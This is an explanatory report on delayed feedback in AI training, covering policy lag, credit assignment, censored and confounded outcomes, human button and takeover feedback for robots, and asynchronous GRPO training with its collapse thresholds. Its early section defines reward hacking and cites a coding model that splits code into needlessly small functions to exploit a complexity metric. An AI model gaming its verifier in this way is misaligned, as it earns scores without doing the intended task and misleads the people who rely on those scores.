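# Delayed outcomes and the speed of feedback in interactive AI training

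## How a training loop uses feedback, and where delay enters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and a training program adjusts the system so that actions with good scores become more likely. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and recommendation systems, and it is now a standard stage in training the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The training program needs the score before it can make the adjustment. A video game returns a score within a fraction of a second, but a cancer screening programme may need years, and by then many things besides the original decision have influenced the result.

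### One turn of the loop

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking a language model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and ends with an answer. A short program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct answer, 77. The model receives a reward of 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the text leading to 77 more likely. The model attempts the next question with its new weights, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times over the same questions.

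A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In another of Lambert's examples, a thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights, so every update produces a slightly different policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the last word of the answer. According to Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, it also includes any tools the model uses and what they return.

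The verifier is whatever scores the attempt. In the arithmetic example it is a few lines of code, but it can also be a person, a laboratory measurement or an event in the world. For programming tasks it is usually a test suite, which gives pass or fail. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that never runs the program. A model writes two to four questions about a proposed fix, searches the surrounding code for evidence on each, and turns the evidence into a score between 0 and 1.

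No verifier measures exactly what its designers want, so a model can score well by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task as intended. This is called reward hacking. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train the coding model inside the editor Cursor, mention a model that splits its code into needlessly small functions because a complexity metric rewards it.

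The update itself has a simple form:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here, s is the situation (the question), a is the action (the answer) and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that answer. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better the answer scored than usual. Suppose the model tries the prime-number question eight times and gets the right answer, 77, twice. The average score is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

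This formula has no time variable, but it assumes that the policy being adjusted is still the one that produced the answer.

### Latency, lag and old attempts

Feedback latency is the clock time between an action and when the learner receives its score. It can be long even without a slow verifier. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) lists the steps of a training cycle: draw questions, generate answers, score them, compute advantages, compute the gradient, change the weights, and copy the new weights to the machines that generate. If each step waits for the one before, every answer comes from the current model. But generating a batch of long answers takes minutes to hours, and the training hardware sits idle meanwhile. Most developers therefore run generation and training in parallel on separate machines.

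Generating attempts ahead of training introduces policy lag, also called staleness, which is the number of weight updates between generating an attempt and learning from it. A system that generates one batch ahead has a lag of at most one update. Deeper queues keep the hardware busier but allow more lag.

Learning is on-policy when the attempts come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an older model or someone else. Lambert notes that perfectly synchronising the model that makes the attempts with the model being trained is technically impossible, so in practice "on-policy" means the two are close enough. Hospital records are an extreme case of off-policy data because doctors took all the actions.

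Off-policy attempts need a correction, usually an importance weight, which is the probability of an action under the policy being trained or evaluated divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If an older model gave an answer with probability 0.2 and the current one would give it with probability 0.4, the weight is 2 and the attempt counts double. Over a long attempt, the weights of the individual steps multiply. If the current model is 5% more likely than the older one to take each of 100 steps, the whole attempt gets a weight of about 130.

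Large weights make the average unreliable because a few attempts dominate it. Effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted cases that an unequally weighted set is worth. A common formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For example, ten attempts, nine with weight 1 and one with weight 10, are worth 19² / 109, or about 3.3, equally weighted attempts. If the older policy never took some action, the archive has no records of that action to reweight, however large it is.

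### Four problems under one name

Delay can affect several parts of a system. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) separates late observations (a robot acts on an old camera image), late actions (a command takes effect some steps after the decision) and late rewards. Late rewards are the concern here, and "the feedback is late" can still mean four different things:

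1. The score arrives after the model has changed. A model writes a program on Monday, the tests finish on Tuesday, and forty updates have happened in between.
2. The score arrives after many actions, so credit is unclear. An agent edits thirty files and then one test fails.
3. The outcome has not arrived when training must go on. A shop retrains its recommendation system tonight, although a customer who saw an offer this morning may buy next month.
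4. The outcome has arrived, but other causes shaped it. Patients on a certain drug die more often, because doctors reserve the drug for the sickest.

These problems can occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another. Faster grading reduces staleness but not confounding. Waiting fills in missing outcomes, but if the model keeps changing in the meantime, the scores will be staler when they arrive.

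Unclear credit has the longest history in the field. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky in 1961, and defines the credit-assignment problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. Sometimes an early action helps only if the right later ones follow. In the standard key-and-door task, an agent must pick up a key, which is useless unless the agent then opens the door. In other tasks, an early action largely decides the result, later actions matter little, and the result takes a long time to appear. Most methods do badly on these tasks because they use recency as a guide to credit, and so reinforce whatever happened just before the reward. Luck makes credit even harder to assign, because a good result can follow an action that did not contribute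 to it, and a single attempt cannot show whether the action contributed.

Many methods also shrink late rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value. Language model training usually skips the discount. The verifier scores the whole answer, and several common algorithms apply that score to every token (a word or piece of a word). They therefore reinforce good steps and mistakes equally within a successful answer. A human rater reading a long transcript has similar trouble finding the step that went wrong.

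Statisticians call an outcome censored when it is missing only because too little time has passed. Developers can easily make the mistake of recording it as a failure. Suppose 10 of every 100 customers who see an offer will eventually buy, but only 3 do so in the first week. A system that retrains after a week and counts the other 97 as refusals will estimate the purchase rate at 3% instead of 10%. It will also come to favor offers that sell quickly, even when others would sell more in the long run. To avoid the wait, developers often use a stand-in outcome (also called a surrogate or proxy), an early measurement such as a click in place of the later purchase.

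Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the action and the outcome, so that their association doesn't reflect the action's true effect. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% among mild cases. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 25 die, compared with 16 of the 100 untreated. The drug helps both groups, but a learner that sees only treatment and death would estimate that it increases deaths. More records of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Long delays give other causes more time to act, but confounding can occur without any delay, as it does here because doctors give the drug mostly to severe patients.

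### Why the clock does not settle the matter

The effect of an hour's delay in scoring depends on what the learner does in the meantime. A learner that makes no decisions or updates while it waits loses only the hour. But if it makes a thousand decisions in that time, it makes all of them without knowing how the first one turned out.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes systems such as ad servers, which must choose advertisements for new visitors before they know whether earlier ones clicked. In its analysis, the effect of delay depends on the largest number of scores outstanding at any moment. One of the paper's methods shows why. It runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, and each copy waits for the score on one decision before making another, so no copy has to handle delayed feedback. But with 99 scores outstanding, the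 method needs 100 copies, and each learns from a hundredth of the data.

The effect of delay depends on whether the options' average payoffs change over time. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for both cases. For a million decisions among a handful of options, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the guaranteed limit on total loss compared with always choosing the best single option is about 1,000 without delay. If every score arrives 100 decisions late, the limit rises by about 100 when average payoffs stay the same, and by about 10,000 when payoffs can shift arbitrarily. The bounds measure delay in decisions, so the time those decisions take doesn't affect them.

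In language model training, policy lag measured in updates is roughly latency divided by the time between updates, so it doesn't change when both grow by the same factor. Longer answers have this effect because they take longer to generate and also make each training batch slower to fill and process. *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training* (Dong, Goel and Yu, 2026) compared questions whose answers averaged about 7,300 tokens with questions whose answers averaged about 11,300. The mean lag was 1.98 updates for the shorter answers and 1.85 for the longer ones.

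Delay still limits how much a system can learn in total. Collecting 10,000 scores one after another, at a day each, takes about 27 years. If a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments in parallel, the same scores take ten days, but the system then makes its choices in ten batches of 1,000 and cannot adjust within a batch. Delays also vary within a single task. Standard methods assume that every action takes the same amount of time, as Tian and Yang (2026) point out in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. This assumption fails when some actions take a second and others take a day.

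### Waiting to train and waiting to find out

Delayed outcomes can hold up training, when the weights can't be updated until the outcomes arrive, or evaluation, when people can't yet tell whether the trained policy works. Sometimes only evaluation is delayed. A developer can train an image reader in days on old scans with known diagnoses, then wait two years to learn how it performs on new patients.

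Updates can also be frequent while some of their effects are slow to appear. Jackson and colleagues can release a new model about every five hours, including the time to run it through a set of tests before release. The tests catch faults that appear immediately. If an effect takes a month to appear, they may have released as many as 144 newer versions by then.

Old records can shorten either wait because their outcomes are already known. But using them risks leakage, where information from after the supposed moment of decision reaches the system during training or testing. For example, a forecasting model trained on newspapers from the day after last year's election will score very well when tested on that election, but the score won't show how well it can forecast.

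### Ten cases, from seconds to years

Delays vary widely across real systems. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a trainer's signal refers to what the system did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) trains an agent whose grader must run the program the agent wrote, which can take less than a second or, for hard problems, days. Cursor's users react within an hour. The later entries in the table give only orders of magnitude.

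| Case | Typical delay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A person gives feedback in real time | Seconds | One signal covers several actions |
| A language model learns from its older versions' answers | Minutes to hours | Policy lag |
| An agent writes machine-learning code | Under a second to days | Unequal waits |
| A coding assistant learns from its users' reactions | Up to an hour, with a new model about every five hours | Reward hacking |
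| The ChatGPT update of April 2025 | Seconds for a rating, days or more for consequences | Stand-in outcomes |
| GPT-5 and protein production | Days or weeks | Slow, costly experiments |
| Purchases and listening habits | Weeks | Outcomes not yet observed |
| Forecasting | Days to years, or none for past events | Leakage |
| Sepsis treatment from hospital records | Days to months | Confounding |
| AI in breast screening | Two years | Delay in evaluation |

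The order follows delay because teams have fewer options when scores take longer to arrive. A team that gets its scores in seconds can fix a bad measure and collect fresh feedback the same afternoon. When scores take months, the team has to rely on early measurements or old records, and must then argue that these can stand in for the result it wants. The order is rough, since a slow grader can delay a coding agent's feedback longer than a laboratory would, and a death from sepsis may come within days, while a forecast about the next decade can take years to resolve.

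## A person giving feedback in real time

Of the ten cases, the delay is shortest when a person watches a system act and presses a button to approve or disapprove. People can react in under a second, but many systems act faster than that. A robot that chooses a new movement every 33 milliseconds makes about 15 choices in half a second, and the training program has to determine which of them the feedback applies to.

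*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the method that later systems built on. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns from these signals to predict the trainer's response to any action in any situation, and it takes the action with the best predicted response. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, because a trainer who disapproves of a bad move in Tetris has already considered the trouble it will cause later. This removes most of the credit-assignment problem, leaving only the short delay between the action and the key press.

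In Tetris, the delay between an action and a person's feedback hardly mattered. Knox and Stone counted each placement of a piece as one action, and the agent made fewer than one per second, so they could credit every signal to the latest placement. Nine people trained agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best earlier programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and learned almost nothing in the first hundred.

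### Spreading one signal over several actions

Knox and Stone's second task, Mountain Car, was faster. A simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out, and it chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. No trainer can label single actions at that rate. The solution was to put a probability distribution on human reaction time and ask, for each recent action, how likely it is that the trainer was responding to that one. Let f(x) be the probability density of a reaction time of x seconds. For an action that began b seconds before the signal and ended e seconds before it,

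credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b

The credits for all recent actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, because people can't respond faster than that.

Suppose an agent takes four actions per second, and the trainer's reaction time is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 1 second. The density is then 1/0.8, or 1.25 per second. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, the credits are:

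| Action | Time before the signal | Part within 0.2–1 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.25 s | 0.05 s | 0.0625 |
| One earlier | 0.25–0.5 s | 0.25 s | 0.3125 |
| Two earlier | 0.5–0.75 s | 0.25 s | 0.3125 |
| Three earlier | 0.75–1 s | 0.25 s | 0.3125 |

The latest action gets little credit because the trainer has barely had time to see it. Anything older than a second gets none.

TAMER and Deep TAMER, its neural-network successor, use these credits differently. TAMER adds up its predictions for the recent actions, weighted by credit, and corrects the model until the total matches the signal. It can therefore explain an approval by attributing all of it to one action. Deep TAMER corrects the prediction for each action separately, minimizing

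credit × (predicted response − actual response)²

The training program then treats every action in the window as approved to some degree, and relies on later signals to identify the ones that only happened around the same time as what the trainer approved of. Warnell and colleagues chose this version because they thought trainers mean their signals to apply to individual actions.

### When the assumed delay is wrong

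For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Deep TAMER used a much longer window of up to 4 seconds. It was tested on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent made about 20 choices per second, so one signal covered 76 choices and each received about 1.3% of the credit. Nine people still trained agents successfully in 15 minutes each, and after seven minutes the agents' average score had passed the trainers' own average.

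Warnell and colleagues also tried a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which describes how fast people can react and has an average delay of a little over half a second. Eight people trained agents with it, and the agents did worse. The likely reason is that trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their signals came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The gamma distribution gives only about 1% of the credit to actions taken that long before a signal, while the uniform window gives them about half.

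A learner that ignores the delay can do worse than one with no trainer, as Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) found in *DQN-TAMER*, using simulated trainers in a small maze and a taxi game. The feedback came immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time, so a learner that treats it as immediate attaches 70% of the signals to the wrong step. Their own method learned well even though it wrongly assumed that all three delays were equally likely. The assumed distribution at least covered the right steps, which the gamma distribution in Bowling mostly did not.

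A wide window can also credit feedback to the wrong action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran Deep TAMER in Minecraft with a window of 0.2 to 2 seconds. The windows of successive signals overlapped, so credit for a turn in one direction also went to turns in the other, and the agent ended up looping between left and right turns.

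### Feedback that depends on the learner

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an alternative to TAMER, handles the delay more simply. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The program shifted each signal back six steps, or 0.198 seconds. For ordinary signals, each earlier step then got 95% of the credit of the step after it, so credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. A separate button for strong praise used 99.99%, so credit took nearly four minutes to halve and the praise applied to almost everything the robot had just done.

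The bigger difference is that a person's rating of an action can depend on how the learner behaved before. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog that took the same mediocre step in every case. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the step +9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, and −18.3 if it had already been behaving in this mediocre way. They were judging whether the dog had improved. Such a judgment is close to the advantage A in the update formula, which measures how much better an action is than usual, and COACH replaces A with the person's signal.

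TAMER treats the trainer's feedback as a fixed score, which can undo its training. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stand still, then gave it one more reward for standing still. That single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so the predicted score fell and the robot drove off. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, but a co-author of the paper trained it, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

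Feedback that depends on the current policy goes out of date as the policy changes. Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH by Arumugam and colleagues, stores past feedback and reuses it, with importance weights to account for how the policy has changed since. The weights can't correct old feedback when the trainer would now disapprove of a step that once deserved praise.

### From buttons to takeovers

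In TAMER and COACH, people taught small agents with key presses alone. Much of the recent work on robots starts with a robot that can already do part of its task, and a person takes over the controls when it goes wrong. A takeover provides more information than a key press because the person also shows the robot what to do instead. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces the development from HG-DAgger, which let the person decide when to take over, to RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward. But the mistake may have begun well before the person took over.

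*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot veering off its path toward a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Slow reflexes are only a small part of the problem. Supervisors also get distracted, and some errors become visible only after they add up. As the robot improves, supervisors begin to trust it to recover by itself, so they may wait longer to take over. A fixed distribution of reaction times would not capture this change.

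Zhu and colleagues model the supervisor as someone who adds up the robot's recent errors and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance, α. If the robot makes an error of 0.1 at every step, the supervisor takes over after 6 steps when α is 0.5 and after 21 steps when α is 2. The method compares stretches of behavior that ended in a takeover with stretches that did not. The takeover stretch must contain more error if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during it as during the other. From many such comparisons, the program learns a penalty for each action, and it trains the robot to avoid heavily penalized actions even in situations where nobody took over.

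The method worked better than ones that ignore the delay, both in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid. Late takeovers were still less useful for training than prompt ones. The method also needs supervisors to report roughly how late they were, which is hard for someone who was late because they weren't paying attention.

A prompt correction may still be a poor one. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as soft guidance, and *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality.

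Other groups try to reduce the number of takeovers. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the supervisor switches control with a foot pedal, which labels every time step as human-controlled or robot-controlled. A model trained on these labels learns to predict takeovers and steers the robot away from situations likely to cause one. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learned agent to decide when to intervene and keeps the person as a backup. In a user study in *MILE* (2025), people intervened around 30 to 40% of the time, so there is plenty of human effort to save.

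### The robot's own delay

A learning robot also has its own delay, because computing an update takes time and its surroundings keep changing meanwhile. In synchronous learning, the robot acts, observes the result and updates its network before acting again. In asynchronous learning, a separate process runs the updates while the robot keeps acting. Language-model developers also generate answers and update the model in parallel, but mainly to keep hardware busy, since a written question doesn't change before the model answers it.

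*Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a Franka Emika Panda arm. The arm had a camera at its tip and had to reach a red bean bag and stay close to it. The larger the bag appeared in the image, the higher the reward. The team ran each method 25 times with small images and 25 times with large ones, for a total of 100 two-hour runs.

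The asynchronous arm chose an action every 40 milliseconds, and the synchronous arm every 75 or 80, depending on image size. The asynchronous arm earned significantly more reward at both sizes. Parsaee and colleagues had expected this to come from a larger number of updates. But with large images the asynchronous arm made fewer updates than either synchronous version and still beat both. They attribute the advantage mainly to the shorter action cycle, which helps in two ways:

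- The arm corrects its course 25 times a second instead of about 13, so its control is finer.
- It collects 108,000 steps of experience in the 72 minutes of actual training, against 57,600 or 54,000.

Every asynchronous run had both benefits, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The earlier paper *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots* (Yuan and Mahmood, 2022) made the same comparison on a different arm but found no gain from cutting the cycle from 80 to 40 milliseconds when updates took little computation. Asynchronous learning did better only when larger images or larger batches lengthened the synchronous cycle to 120 or 200 milliseconds. The slowest cycle hurt performance more when the target moved than when it stayed still. With only five runs per setting, the study could have missed a modest gain from the shorter cycle. Yuan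 and Mahmood also suggest that very short cycles can make learning harder, partly because information about rewards has to pass back through more steps.

A robot without a spare processor can get some of the benefit by acting first and learning afterwards. Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, tested this with a robot arm moving toward an egg. Four people tried to stop the arm at the last moment by pressing a button, which the agent had learned to obey. The researchers added 50 milliseconds to the learning step to imitate a heavier computation. When the agent acted first, about as many eggs broke as with a hard-wired stop button, and when it learned first, more than four times as many broke.

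### Which tasks tolerate a late signal

Delayed human feedback does little harm when the agent acts more slowly than the person responds, as in Tetris. Trainers can often slow a simulator to achieve this, as Arumugam and colleagues did by running Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed, but they can't slow a helicopter in flight. Delay also matters less when one action continues for a while. A robot rolling toward a ball chooses "forward" dozens of times in a row, so feedback assigned to a moment a few steps off still credits the right action.

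Late feedback is much more of a problem in tasks that require quick alternation between opposite actions, as the looping Minecraft agent showed, and in tasks where a mistake is final. Disapproval after an egg breaks may improve the next attempt, but it can't undo the damage.

Success rates can also understate the effects of delay. *CARE* (2026) tested a transport robot guided by a human operator and delayed the operator's response to the robot's movements by up to 2 seconds. The share of successful runs changed less than the share in which the robot stalled or lost track of the operator.

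Knox and Stone left open what to do when a trainer can't judge an action within a few seconds, because the behavior is hidden or its results come later. A better estimate of reaction time wouldn't help, since the trainer doesn't yet know which key to press.

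## Training a language model on answers from its older versions

When a person trains a robot with a button, the delay comes from human reaction time, but when a language model practices mathematics, most of the delay comes from writing the answers, since a short program checks each one almost at once. Training continues while the answers are being written, so the model that wrote an answer is out of date by the time the answer reaches the training program.

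With ordinary methods, accuracy starts to fall when this policy lag reaches a few updates. With corrections, research groups have trained on answers hundreds of updates old, and in one case about a thousand, with little or no drop in accuracy. The limit also depends on how much each update changes the model, so it varies between runs.

### Why generation and training run in parallel

On one H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centers, a 7-billion-parameter model generates about 6,300 tokens per second, and a 32-billion-parameter model generates about 1,200. Hugging Face used these speeds to calculate how long one H100 would take to generate a typical batch of 512 answers, eight for each of 64 questions.

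| Length of each answer | 7-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 tokens | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 tokens | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

Eight processors cut the longest of these times to about 28 minutes. But the answers to a single question can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the training program can't compute the group's average score until the slowest answer is finished.

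Running generation and training in parallel removes most of this waiting. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), an update on six processors took 97 seconds when generation and training alternated and 26 seconds when they overlapped. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cut the training time of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41 hours to 14.8. The model scored 42.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, compared with 42.0% when trained with the slower method. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters also trained faster, and their scores matched or slightly beat those from the slower method.

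### Measuring the lag

Lag is roughly latency divided by the time between updates. Li and colleagues split it into generation lag, which builds up while the model is writing, and waiting lag, which builds up while the finished attempt sits in a pool until the training program uses it.

Waiting lag follows from Little's law, a result from the study of queues. The average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which items leave multiplied by the average time each one waits. The training program removes one batch per update, so

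waiting lag = attempts in the pool / attempts used per update

In Li and colleagues' experiments, each update used 144 attempts and took 26 seconds. At that rate, if the pool holds 720 finished attempts, the average attempt waits 5 updates, or 130 seconds. If the model took 78 seconds to write the attempt, another 3 updates passed during the writing. The model has then been updated 8 times since it started the attempt, which is the total latency of 208 seconds divided by 26 seconds per update.

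Some systems, such as AReaL, load new weights in the middle of an answer and finish it with them, so the early tokens come from an older model than the late ones. In the example, the average token would be about 1.5 updates old when the answer ended and 6.5 updates old when training used it.

Faster generation can increase the lag. If the generating machines produce 160 attempts per update and training uses only 144, the pool grows by 16 with each update. After 90 updates it holds 1,440 extra attempts, which adds 10 updates of lag without speeding up training. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in an uncontrolled run, where the pool stayed overfull and waiting lag rose while generation lag stayed fairly steady.

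Even an attempt with no lag is slightly off-policy. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026, *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*).

### Why old information makes training overshoot

A simple calculation shows why lag and step size have to be considered together. Suppose training tries to bring a single number, x, to 0, where the loss is cx²/2. The constant c is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of 0. The gradient is cx, and each update subtracts the gradient times a step size, η. If the gradient is always k updates old, the rule is

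x(t + 1) = x(t) − ηc · x(t − k)

When ηc = 1 and there is no delay, x goes from 1 to 0 in one update and stays there. With a gradient one update old, x cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. When x reaches 0, the next update still uses the gradient from when x was 1, which pushes x past the target.

Such a cycle, which neither grows nor shrinks, marks the limit of stability. To find it for any delay, put x(t) = zᵗ, where z is a complex number of size 1 and angle θ. The rule becomes

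zᵏ(1 − z) = ηc

The right side is a positive number, so the angles on the left must cancel, which gives θ = π/(2k + 1). The size of 1 − z is 2 sin(θ/2). Training is therefore stable only if

ηc < 2 sin(π / (2(2k + 1)))

| Delay k, in updates | Largest stable step size × curvature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.185 |
| 16 | 0.095 |

For long delays the limit is close to π/(2k + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe step.

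When a language model is trained on old answers, the training program computes a new gradient from those answers and the current weights, whereas this calculation reuses old gradients. Importance weights also correct part of the mismatch between the old answers and the current model. A language model has billions of weights, and the scores on its answers are noisy. The calculation suggests how lag should trade off against step size, but it can't supply the numbers for a real model.

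### When training collapses

Most experiments on lag use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question, as in the prime-number example, and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It also gives each token its own importance weight.

GRPO clips these weights, usually at 0.8 and 1.2, to keep the model from changing too much in response to one batch. If a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.6, because its weight then exceeds 1.2. A token in a bad answer stops contributing once its weight falls below 0.8.

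Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, ran GRPO with no other correction for lag. They trained two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Every 8, 16 or 32 updates, they copied the new weights to the machines that generate answers. With an interval of S updates, the lag rises from 0 to S − 1 and then drops back to 0. They tested each interval with four learning rates, or step sizes.

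In many runs, the average reward rose and then dropped abruptly. The table gives the number of updates before this collapse. The two Llama models had identical results. The last column shows a smaller experiment on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

| Learning rate | Llama, S = 8 | Llama, S = 16 | Llama, S = 32 | Qwen3-8B, S = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
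| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 | Stable |

Llama runs collapsed when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was too large. In the table, this product was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less for every stable run and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more for every run that collapsed. Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halved the highest stable learning rate, much as the simple calculation predicts.

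Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect when the collapse happened. The number of updates at collapse multiplied by the learning rate was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the Llama models and 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ for Qwen3-8B.

A lower learning rate may only postpone the collapse. With weights copied every 32 updates, a tenfold cut in the learning rate moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Anyone who stopped that run at update 300 would have thought the lower rate had worked. Lowering the rate slightly further, to 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, did solve the problem. If the delay had still been proportional to the cut in learning rate, the 3-billion-parameter model would have collapsed at update 400, but it was still stable after about 1,400.

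Song and colleagues also checked whether the similarity in direction between consecutive gradients could warn of a collapse. In runs near the stability limit, this similarity fell to the level of a healthy run and rose again only shortly before the collapse, so a low value during training did not guarantee that a run was safe.

Song and colleagues base their explanation on the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. The common optimizer they used rescales gradients, so the size of each change depends mostly on the learning rate. If old answers keep pushing the model in one direction, it moves roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. Collapse would then come after a fixed distance, once the model has left the region where its training signal is reliable. This explanation fits the table, but they didn't measure the distance or direction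 directly.

The collapse times match exactly partly because of rounding. A collapse becomes visible only when the generating machines start using a new copy of the weights, so every recorded time is a multiple of the interval. At an interval of 32 and the highest learning rate, the first new copy was already bad, so the model could have failed at any point in the first 32 updates.

The models were also small by current standards, and all the tasks were mathematical. Most configurations used a single random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and the sampling of answers. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model at an interval of 32, where three seeds gave the same collapse times. Song and colleagues therefore recommend a rough search over both settings for each new model, followed by a test as long as the planned run.

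### Capping the lag

A direct remedy is to stop generation from running too far ahead of training. Some of the libraries that Hugging Face surveyed label each attempt with the version of the model that wrote it and drop attempts that are too old, which wastes the work of writing them. AReaL avoids most of this waste by controlling when generation starts. It sends out a new request only if

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + h

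Here, N is the total number of attempts requested so far, including the new one; B is the number each training step uses; i is the number of completed steps; and h is the cap. The brackets mean rounding down. If each step uses 512 attempts, the cap is 4 and training has completed 10 steps, AReaL can request up to 15 × 512, or 7,680, attempts in total. Training has already used 5,120 of them, so at most 2,560 can be in progress or waiting. With a very tight cap, a few extremely long answers can hold up all the new ones.

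Fu and colleagues combined the cap with a change to clipping. Ordinary clipping compares the current model with the one that wrote the answer, so when the answer is old, it holds the current model close to an older and usually worse version of itself. Their method instead clips against a snapshot of the model taken just before each training step, and uses a separate importance weight to correct for the age of the answer.

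Suppose a token in a good answer had probability 0.2 under the old model, 0.4 under the snapshot and 0.44 under the current model. Ordinary clipping drops the token because the ratio of its current probability to its old one is 2.2, far above the limit of 1.2. The new method keeps the token because it compares the current model with the snapshot, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. It then multiplies this by the snapshot's ratio to the old model, 2, for a total weight of 2.2.

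The next table gives AIME scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model under different caps. Without any lag, the model scored 42.0%.

| Cap, in training steps | Ordinary clipping | Clipping against a snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No cap | 34.0% | 36.9% |

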